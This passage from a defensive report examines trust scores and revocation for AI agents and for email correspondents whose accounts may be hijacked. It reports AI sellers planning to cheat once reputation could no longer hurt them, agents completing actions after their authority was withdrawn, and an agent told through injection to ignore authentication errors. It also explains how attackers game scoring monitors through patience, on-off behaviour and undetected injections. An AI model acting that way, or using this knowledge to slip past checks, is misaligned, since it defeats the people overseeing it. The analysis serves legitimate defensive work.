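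Recent scoring systems for AI rate agents or the skills that agents install, not outside correspondents. Nobody seems to have tested using one for someone like Dana. Scoring her would also require someone to label her messages as good or bad. The company can check an invoice against the goods received, but only once the goods arrive. It can't automatically label a request to change bank details as bad, because the request may be honest.

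### Counting good and bad messages

A simple and widely copied score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online marketplaces. If *r* is the number of good transactions and *s* the number of bad ones, the score is:

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score is the expected chance that the next transaction will be good, given the record so far. A stranger starts at 0.5. After 100 good messages, Dana's score is 101/102, or 0.990. One bad message lowers it only to 101/103, or 0.981, and it would take 101 bad messages in a row to bring her below 0.5. This slow decline is sensible if her honesty never changes, because one failure in 101 is then weak evidence of a problem, but it is a bad rule if somebody stole her account yesterday.

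Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, φ, between 0 and 1. The software multiplies both old counts by φ before adding the latest result. With φ = 0.9, a long run of good messages raises *r* to a limit of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which gives Dana a score of 11/12, or 0.917. A bad message then makes *r* = 9 and *s* = 1, which lowers her score to 10/12, or 0.833. Her score falls below 0.5 after seven bad messages in a row.

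Forgetting also makes bad conduct fade. If Dana's later messages are good, the effect of the bad one halves about every seven messages. A long good record loses its value too. A new sender reaches 0.9 after 16 good messages, or about eight weeks at two messages a week, so most of Dana's eleven months of messages add almost nothing to the score.

Jøsang and Ismail also let ratings from high-value transactions count for more. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. If ratings count in proportion to price, a few honest sales of cheap items don't earn a seller much trust for an expensive sale.

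### Decay while nothing happens

A forgetting factor that works per message has no effect while Dana is silent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, makes the score fall with time instead:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ · e^(−λ*t*)

Here *T*₀ is the score at the last update and *t* is the number of days since then. At the default rate of λ = 0.01 a day, the score halves in ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 days. A skill that starts with a score of 1.0 drops out of the highest of four trust levels after 29 days and into the lowest after 139 days.

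The formula is for skills that nobody maintains. Bhardwaj chose the rate to match the finding that abandoned software is more likely to have unpatched flaws after three to six months, but that finding doesn't show that 69 days is right for a supplier's account manager. When somebody updates a skill, the software calculates a new score from the author's identity, an analysis of the code, the skill's use by others and its security record. Merely restoring Dana's score whenever she wrote would have the same weakness as an expiry date that any message extends.

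### Scores that fall faster than they rise

A rule can also make one bad message cost more than one good message earns. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, do this in a program that checks every tool call an agent makes. With the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and its score *t* changes as follows:

- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*).
- After an anomaly, *t* becomes 0.7*t*.

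An anomaly is a request that AgentCap denies, or a completed call that the surrounding software labels as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row lower a score of 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent loses its authority to change things. After the third, AgentCap revokes all its permissions and confines it to a sandbox.

Recovery is slow. AgentCap's example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single anomaly closes that action. Each normal outcome then shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by 1%. To get from 0.56 back to 0.8, the gap has to shrink from 0.44 to 0.2:

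0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2
*n* ≥ ln(0.2/0.44) / ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5

The agent needs 79 normal outcomes. If the company used this rule for Dana and she wrote 104 times a year, she would need about nine months to recover from one false alarm.

The table compares the three rules for a sender with 100 good messages.

| Rule | Score after 100 good messages | Score after one bad message | Bad messages in a row to fall below 0.5 |
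|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation, no forgetting | 0.990 | 0.981 | 101 |
| Beta reputation, φ = 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 7 |
| AgentCap's defaults, starting at 0.8 | 0.927 | 0.649 | 2 |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. The agent ended up in the sandbox after anywhere from one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial always went through. But one legitimate request per trial reveals little about how false alarms add up over a long relationship. If a share *f* of an honest sender's messages set off an alarm, her average score under the default rule settles at:

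0.01(1 − *f*) / [0.01(1 − *f*) + 0.3*f*]

With 1% false alarms this is 0.77, which is already too low to send money under the bank policy. With 5% it is 0.39, about where an AgentCap agent loses its authority to change things. So a harsh penalty is practical only if alarms are rarely wrong.

### Two systems for catching sleeper agents

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses beta scores to protect teams of AI agents from a member that behaves well until something triggers it. A small model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction isn't clearly harmless, a jury of other agents votes on it, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict updates the sender's score, and an unsafe message counts for much more than a safe one. When the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy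 that has none of its memory.

The researchers tested this on teams that wrote code, using four agent frameworks and five language models. They mixed in one malicious task for every five ordinary programming tasks. For comparison, they also tried isolating an agent after its first failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
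| None | 0.0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The score's tolerance let slightly more attacks through but avoided most of the disruption. Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust without its trust history. The share of attacks it blocked fell by about 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and model, and it raised more false alarms. This is fairly good evidence that a record of past conduct helps detect a dishonest agent. However, the malicious material came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, which look much less ordinary than a false account number in a polite email. The company also can't replace Dana with a clean copy.

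A single score can hide the fact that an agent is pleasant to work with but no longer truthful. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent five scores, for the reliability of its claims, its behaviour towards others, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score works like the beta formula, with a forgetting factor and a triple penalty for failures. A low reliability score lowers the other four, and the combined score stays close to the lowest of the five. The controller recalculates every permission at each step, so an agent can't keep a permission just because it had a high score earlier.

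Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation of one agent, repeated 400 times. At step 80, the agent's claims became unreliable and its pass rate on reliability checks fell from about 90% to 30%, though it still behaved cooperatively. The controller revoked its high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later.

That speed depends on the set-up. A score with a triple penalty settles at 0.75 for an agent that passes 90% of its checks, so the agent was never far above the threshold of 0.55. The simulation also used random passes and failures instead of a language model and messages, and it assumed that each of the five scores was based on an informative check. A thief who sends nine accurate invoices and one false account number wouldn't fail 70% of the checks.

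### A patient attacker

A fraudster can raise his score by behaving well, and the scoring rule determines how much he gains from this. Under AgentCap's defaults, an agent with a perfect score of 1.0 goes into the sandbox after four anomalies in a row instead of three, so years of good conduct would allow it one extra anomaly.

An attacker gains much more from a high score if it opens new actions. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood et al., 2025) proposes running agents in environments that become less strict as their trust scores rise, so that highly trusted agents have greater access to resources. Credentials and other rules also apply, but an agent that plans to misbehave can still earn the extra access by waiting.

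Language models can work out this strategy for themselves. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that in simulated online markets where reputation was the only safeguard, every AI seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. The researchers questioned the sellers about their intentions, so this result does not measure how many actually cheated.

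A score can also carry over from harmless requests to dangerous ones. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studied a system that gives each task to the agent with the best record in the relevant skill and borrows evidence from an agent's other skills. An attacker with no record of phone tasks needed only one fabricated success in note-taking to be given them. With no evidence from phone tasks, the borrowed evidence determined the whole score, however little weight it had.

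The beta formula is less affected by a single success because it starts with the equivalent of one good and one bad result. Suppose each correct invoice counts as 5% of a good result for requests to change bank details. One invoice raises Dana's score for those requests only from 0.5 to 0.512, but 100 invoices raise it to 0.857. The company can avoid this by keeping separate scores and carrying nothing over to the one for bank details.

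### Alternating good and bad conduct

In an on-off attack, the attacker misbehaves, rebuilds his score with good conduct, and misbehaves again. A simple average defends poorly against this, as Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu pointed out in *TrustGuard*, a 2005 paper on networks of computers that rate each other. Their score gives sudden falls more weight than rises, to make the attacker do as much honest work as possible for each chance to cheat.

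*Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) simulated the attack on a system that rates computers for their work. A malicious computer reached a score of 0.8165 over five good tasks and then gave dishonest feedback. Its score fell quickly but returned to 0.8045 after four more tasks. The score recovered slowly when the researchers added a forgetting factor and a circuit-breaker, which reacted at the sixth task. They added both at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

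AgentCap's slow recovery makes the attack harder but still possible. Under the default rule, an agent that causes one anomaly after every 21 normal outcomes never falls below 0.3, so it never goes into the sandbox, although it loses some permissions. To be allowed to send money each time, it has to wait for 79 normal outcomes. For a correspondent, that could mean 79 harmless emails, which a program can write in minutes. To slow this down, the company could count at most one good message a week.

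An agent that mixes good and bad conduct can be hard for a tolerant system to catch. In a 100-turn case study of DynaTrust, a malicious agent's score dropped sharply at turn 7 and again at turn 34, with partial recoveries in between. DynaTrust didn't isolate the agent until turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. In the 62 turns between the first drop and isolation, the system could still block individual instructions, but the agent remained part of the team.

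Existing ways of letting trust recover could be exploited, so Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, tried to separate temporary errors from disguised malice in a simulated sensor network. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) instead makes the scoring unpredictable. It updates the trust between AI agents on randomly chosen questions and hides the scores from them, so an attacker can't tell when good behaviour will count. A clerk could pick some of Dana's messages at random and check them thoroughly. Random checks work better against repeated small frauds than against a single large one.

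### A thief who inherits the score

A thief who takes over Dana's account also gets her trust score. The software lowers the score only after it has recognised bad conduct, which may be after the agent has paid him. Neither an expiry date nor even AgentCap's steep penalty does much against a thief who needs only one payment.

The company could judge each message on its own evidence as well as on the sender's record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of agents that answer the same question and combine their answers by weighted vote. Some attackers answered honestly until they had a good reputation. MiniRep reduces an agent's weight if its current answer looks wrong or manipulative, whatever its record. On a set of mathematics problems, it got 61.95% right under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven other methods, one of which was beta reputation.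 These averages cover seven kinds of attack, so they don't show how much MiniRep helps against attackers who first build a reputation.

MiniRep scores an answer partly by how well it agrees with other answers. The purchasing agent has only one message about the supplier's new bank, and the thief wrote it, so somebody has to phone the supplier to get a second answer for comparison.

Dana's score also stays high if she changes teams, as long as her messages are accurate.

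### Bad messages that count as good

Every scoring rule depends on detecting bad conduct. If an injected instruction succeeds without anyone noticing, the software records a normal outcome, and AgentCap's rule would raise a trust score from 0.8 to 0.802.

In the MemGhost experiments on planting false memories, a monitor missed about 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw. Suppose the company's alarms miss the same share, and every message a thief sends from Dana's mailbox is malicious. He could send 14 messages on average before the first alarm. Under AgentCap's rule, without sandboxing, his average score would settle at 0.31. An honest sender whose messages set off false alarms 5% of the time would average 0.39, so the score would barely distinguish them.

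### Scores that only take permissions away

A defender of trust scores can accept all of this and still use them, as long as a low score can remove permissions and a high score can't add any. The company would keep Dana's permission table and allow an action *a* only if the table permits it and her score *t* is at or above the threshold for that action, θₐ:

Allow(*a*) = Table(*a*) ∧ (*t* ≥ θₐ)

The table still limits what a patient fraudster can do, however high his score. AgentCap similarly gives an agent a permission only if seven conditions hold. One is based on the score, and another on the origin of important values such as a payment's recipient.

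No threshold should be higher than a new sender's starting score, so that a good record can't earn new permissions. If new senders started at 0.8 and payments required 0.9, an agent under AgentCap's rule could gain access to payments after 69 normal outcomes. Letting scores recover causes the same problem, because a thief who has set off one alarm can win back the lost permission by sending harmless messages. A person should therefore decide when to restore it.

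The results for the combined design are encouraging, but they don't show how much the trust score contributed. On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test a version without the trust score, and the other six conditions may account for most of the improvement. Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o used values the policy had failed to protect, and a trust score wouldn't have caught those attacks unless something else flagged them.

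DynaTrust provides more direct evidence, because performance got worse when Li and colleagues removed the trust history. Its agents start with the maximum score of 1.0. A high score gives an agent more weight on juries, and the researchers acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could use this to protect one another.

An attacker can exploit even a score that only removes permissions. If the company counted every email sent in Dana's name, a rival could ruin her score with three forged messages and delay the supplier's deliveries. The software should count only messages that pass authentication and come from her address on file. A low score may mean that a thief is using her account, that the software raised a false alarm, or that Dana was careless that week, so it should prompt a clerk to call the supplier and find out which.

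## Withdrawing trust from a correspondent

Suppose Dana's score drops, the clerk phones the supplier on Wednesday morning, and the supplier finds that a thief has been using Dana's mailbox since Monday. The clerk can take Dana off the allowlist in seconds, but the thief's messages have already had effects. The purchasing agent has queued an $8,000 invoice that the clerk approved earlier that morning, recorded a false delivery date, and saved a note that the supplier is moving to a new bank. The clerk has also let a freight company's agent see the unloading schedule, because the thief, writing as Dana, asked her to.

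A full revocation has six steps:

1. A person or program notices a warning sign.
2. Someone decides whether to suspend or end the trust.
3. The company notifies every system that relies on it.
4. Those systems stop any actions still under way.
5. The company finds and removes what the thief left behind.
6. It restores the trust if the supplier meets certain conditions.

### Suspending before the facts are in

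Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead a company to revoke an agent's own credentials, including leaked credentials, unusual patterns of tool calls, detected injections and poisoned memory. Most of these would also be warning signs about a correspondent, though a call from the supplier would be a stronger sign.

They also distinguish four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension blocks new actions but keeps the records. If the clerk deletes everything about Dana on Wednesday morning, that may destroy the evidence of what the thief did.

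A suspension is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a permanent revocation. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the most a thief could take in a day, and *C* the cost of suspending an honest Dana for a day. Suspending her is worthwhile if:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

With the earlier ceiling of $12,800 for *L* and an invented $400 for *C*, the threshold is 400/13,200, or about 3%. The company should suspend her if more than one in 33 such alarms is real. It can reduce *C* by suspending only her invoices and still accepting delivery dates as proposals.

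### Revocation lists and the trouble with asking

Web browsers have handled certificate revocation for decades. A certificate issuer can publish a revocation list of the serial numbers of certificates that browsers should no longer accept. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 such lists, totaling 300 MB. That is too much for every browser to keep downloading, so browsers used to check each certificate with the issuer when they encountered it.

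ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why these online checks failed. A browser can't always reach the issuer. For example, a Wi-Fi network may block all other traffic until the user signs in on a secure page. A browser that required an answer couldn't have loaded that page, so browsers accepted the certificate when they got no answer. But an attacker who can intercept the connection to a website can often block the check too. The post compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds, and they revealed to the issuer which sites a person visited.

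Chrome sends browsers a list of important revocations through its update system. To hide a revocation, an attacker would have to block updates continuously from the time it was issued, which is much harder than blocking one check. However, Mozilla says Chrome's list covers only about 1% of four million revocations. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Firefox now stores a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours, using about 300 kB a day.

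The manufacturing company has far fewer correspondents, so its agent can keep a complete local list of suspended senders. If the agent has to ask a central server and gets no reply, the company faces the browsers' dilemma. Accepting Dana's message could mean trusting the thief, while rejecting it could cut off an honest supplier. The company can set a different rule for each action, so that the agent still records a proposed delivery date but doesn't pay an invoice until the server responds.

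### Signals between companies

Revocation can also be slow inside one company's systems. When an employee signs in, an identity provider gives her program an access token, which other services accept until it expires. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an attacker's token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account.

Microsoft addresses this with continuous access evaluation. Services such as Exchange Online subscribe to events about each user, such as a disabled account or a changed password, and can then refuse a token before it expires. This usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because services no longer depend on expiry alone, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*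 (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a signal never arrives, a longer-lived token gives a thief more time to use it.

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such events between organisations. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with two sets of event types. Several would be useful for Dana:

- A "credential compromise" event could report the theft of her password.
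- An "identifier recycled" event, from the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID RISC Profile Specification* (2025), could report that her old address now belongs to someone else.
- A "token claims change" event, which Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, illustrate with a changed role, could report that she has moved to another team.

The manufacturing company would learn from the last of these events what it can otherwise learn only by calling. But the supplier would have to send the events, and the company would have to connect them to its agent's trust records. The standard covers systems that have agreed to cooperate, and ordinary email correspondence involves no such agreement. Microsoft's version doesn't support guest accounts, which companies commonly give to outsiders.

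### Trust that needs a regular heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to revoke agents created by other agents that works even if no revocation notice arrives. The parent agent regularly sends its children a short, signed, time-stamped message called a heartbeat. Whenever a child asks a service to do something, it must present a recent heartbeat along with its own signature. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age, using a stored public key and its own clock. To revoke the children, the operator stops the parent, and the children's last heartbeats soon become too old for services to accept.

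The longest a child can keep working after that, *W*, is:

*W* ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ + Δ*h* + ε

Here *W*ₘₐₓ is the oldest heartbeat a service accepts, Δ*h* is the time between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With a 30-second age limit, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the bound is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In a test, five agents running GPT-4o-mini with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after the parent stopped, and could have continued until the tokens expired. With heartbeats, the agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. One agent, given an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors, kept trying, but every call failed.

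If the supplier's agents used this system, the supplier could stop sending heartbeats to a hijacked agent, and the purchasing agent would reject that agent's messages within 40 seconds. But the 40 seconds start when the supplier stops the heartbeats, which may be days after the hijacking. In Deochake's test of a stolen key, the thief and the real agent both had access until the parent stopped sending heartbeats. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can also produce heartbeats.

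Software can do a lot in 40 seconds. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 calls a second. At that rate, 40 seconds allows about 4,000, so the company still needs to cap what an agent can do in that time.

Shorter limits also shut out more honest agents. In Deochake's simulation, with 10% of heartbeats lost, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests under a 30-second limit and 1.11% under a 10-second limit. An attacker who blocks the heartbeats can cut off an honest agent completely, and a service can't tell this apart from a real revocation.

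### When hundreds of organisations have to revoke

The theft of access tokens from Salesloft in 2025 shows how slowly revocation can spread. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their customer databases and other services. The thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's account, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, gives most of the later dates:

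- From 8 to at least 18 August, the thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases.
- On 9 August, they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens. It revoked them and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

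The Salesforce tokens therefore remained usable for 12 days after the first known misuse, and the email tokens for about 19. A Google analyst estimated that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

Salesloft's first alert asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The thieves also had tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect, including Slack and Microsoft Azure. Google eventually advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Each customer had to list its own connections and revoke the credentials for each.

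The thieves had also searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable these, so they would still work until their owners replaced them. If Dana's mailbox contained a password for the manufacturing company's supplier portal, the company would need to change that too.

### Payments already in the queue

At 10:00 on Wednesday, the purchasing agent reads the clerk's approval of the $8,000 invoice. At 10:05, the clerk learns of the theft and withdraws the approval. At 10:06, the agent sends the payment. The invoice and the supplier's record haven't changed, so the payment may go through normally.

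*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 fixed security flaws of a related kind, 13 of them in OpenClaw and the rest in Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. In 12, including the OpenClaw flaw described earlier that stored an approval for a wrapper program, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, or carry out a queued action after its owner had tightened the rules. These cases show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how often.

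Santos-Grueiro then tested how five models behave when authority disappears during a task. The agents changed records in 18 simulated jobs. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions for that approval, still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something else the action depended on, such as the version of a record. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status. Each job had two such midway changes, giving 36 runs per model in each of these three setups. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised action.

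| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's systems refused some of its runs.

When nothing signaled that the agent had lost its authority, every model still finished the job in most cases, but in 22 of these 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

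A notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. The status tool worked well only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen sent the change at the same time as the preparation step, so the notice arrived too late. The jobs were synthetic and each ran only once per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between silence and a notice is large.

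### Checking when the action takes effect

Even an attentive model can't act on a withdrawal that happens after its last turn. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a framework for building agents. A model requested a change, a person approved it, and LangChain carried it out without checking the current state again. In all 28 cases where something relevant changed while the request was waiting for approval, the model had no chance to respond and LangChain made the requested change without authority.

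Another check just before the action shortens the gap but doesn't close it. In a separate test, the software checked both the approval and the record before making a change. It stopped every change whose approval was already gone, but allowed all 15 whose approval disappeared just after the check.

The service that makes the change therefore has to check authority and act in a single step that nothing can interrupt. For the supplier's invoice, this check belongs in the payment system, not in the agent. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation. In simplified form, a justification *J* is valid if:

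Valid(*J*) = Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible

For the invoice to be paid, the clerk's approval must still be in force, and the facts it relied on, such as the account on file, must be current. Any required phone call must be complete. The payment must match the approved payee and amount, and this route must not be blocked, for instance by Dana's suspension.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose one clerk approves an invoice against version 7 of the supplier's record, and somebody then changes the record. A second clerk approves the invoice against version 8 but later withdraws her approval. A program that checks each condition separately would pay the invoice even though neither approval is valid, because the first clerk's approval has not been withdrawn and the second clerk's was for the current version.

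Santos-Grueiro also tested this on coding agents that fixed bugs and published the result. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish after their permission had silently ended. Without a check on the permission, all 12 succeeded, and the code passed its tests. When the check was added, it blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed, so a refusal at the last moment doesn't have to end the task.

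The single step is harder if one system holds the approvals and another makes the payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a single-use reservation for one exact action, and the payment system uses it up when it pays. If the clerk withdraws her approval after the reservation exists, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. That gap can be very short. On cloud servers, more than 95% of unrelated actions completed when reservations lasted a tenth of a second.

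The check catches only the cases the company has written into its rules. If the rules don't link Dana's suspension to her pending invoices, the payment system will pay them. The check also can't recall money or information that has already gone out.

### Finding what the thief left behind

Removing Dana's allowlist entry doesn't remove the false delivery date, the note about a new bank, her messages in the agent's context or the freight agent's access. The search for these has to start from the thief's first sign-in on Monday, since his first suspicious message may have come later.

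The clerk can start with every message from Dana's account since then and find each note, record and outgoing message that drew on one of them. She then looks for anything that drew on those, and continues until she finds nothing new. If the agent cancelled a lorry because of a delivery date the thief sent, she needs to find the cancellation as well as the date.

Labels that track where data came from, like those Costa and colleagues use, would make this much faster, because the software could list everything labelled with Dana's name. The labels can also cover too much. If the agent handles all its correspondents in one session, Dana's messages are in its context when it writes about other suppliers, so a cautious system would label all that work as possibly affected. Using a separate session for each sender makes the clean-up easier.

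A simpler approach is to restore the agent's memory and records from a copy made before Monday. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes an automated version for groups of agents, in which software cuts off an agent that behaves abnormally and rolls back the state it shares with the others. Restoring the copy removes false notes that nobody has found, but it also removes two days of legitimate updates from every other supplier, which someone must enter again. It doesn't reverse anything outside the restored systems, such as an email or a payment.

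The company also has to restart any running session, because deleting a line from a memory file doesn't remove it from a context that already contains it. In a new session, the clerk can then ask the agent which bank the supplier uses. A correct answer is only weak evidence of success, because MemGhost showed that a false memory can stay hidden until a relevant question comes up.

The freight agent's access is a separate problem. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes restricting what an agent can do when someone further up the chain that gave it permission has become unsafe, without waiting for the permission to expire. But the company's logistics manager may have approved the same access independently. *VERA* (2026) would withdraw only the approval that depended on Dana, so the freight agent would keep its access if the manager's approval was still valid.

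To withdraw trust from a correspondent, the company needs a record of who authorised each permission and a way to send the revocation to every program that enforces it. Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen lack the second by default, and that the Model Context Protocol provides it only partly.

### Alarms that are false, or planted

Even a carefully designed trap can catch a legitimate agent. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers planted decoy login credentials and revoked the access of any agent that used them. In one run, three attacking agents lost access on first use, the system denied their next 58 requests, and other agents kept working. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead, and lost access.

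An attacker could try to cause such a mistake deliberately. A rival supplier might email the manufacturing company to say that someone has hacked Dana's account, or lead her firm's agent to a decoy. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes an agent that shut down another agent's task without having authority over that agent. The paper proposes holding such a request until the agent that created both of them confirms it. The manufacturing company could respond to an unverified warning about Dana by phoning her firm, but suspend her immediately if the warning came from her firm's finance department on the number already on file.

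A thief can also use a warning to cut the clerk off from people who might expose him. He could write from Dana's mailbox that criminals have taken over the supplier's phone lines, and give a new number for urgent questions. The clerk may reasonably be more careful with the old number, but she shouldn't trust the new one. A warning should be able to remove permissions, but not add a contact or approve a replacement account.

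Repeated false alarms create another risk. If a thief sets off ten of them before his real attack, the clerk may ignore the eleventh. The company should record which source raised each alarm. Ten false reports from one anonymous address are a good reason to distrust that address, but little reason to doubt a later warning from the supplier itself.

### Letting Dana back in

If the thief has set up a rule that forwards Dana's mail, he can still read it after her password is changed. The supplier should confirm, in a call to the phone number already on file, that it has ended all of the thief's sessions and removed any rules or connected apps he added. Dana should also go through the requests sent since Monday and say which were hers.

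The supplier's systems might send an automatic signal when they enable her account again. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0*, a 2025 draft by Hunt, Bradley and colleagues, includes such a signal. It would show that she can sign in, but not that the manufacturing company has removed the thief's notes from its agent's memory. A clerk should check both before restoring anything.

The company can then restore Dana's permissions in stages, first for proposed delivery dates, then for invoices after the clerk has checked a few by hand. The approvals that the clerk withdrew on Wednesday should stay withdrawn, because some may cover the thief's requests. Dana's messages from before Monday are still good evidence of her honesty, and the thief's messages shouldn't count for or against her.

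If the investigation finds that Dana sent the false invoice herself, the company has no reason to restore her access. If she has only changed teams, her successor needs a new entry with its own checks, even if the supplier gives him her old email address.
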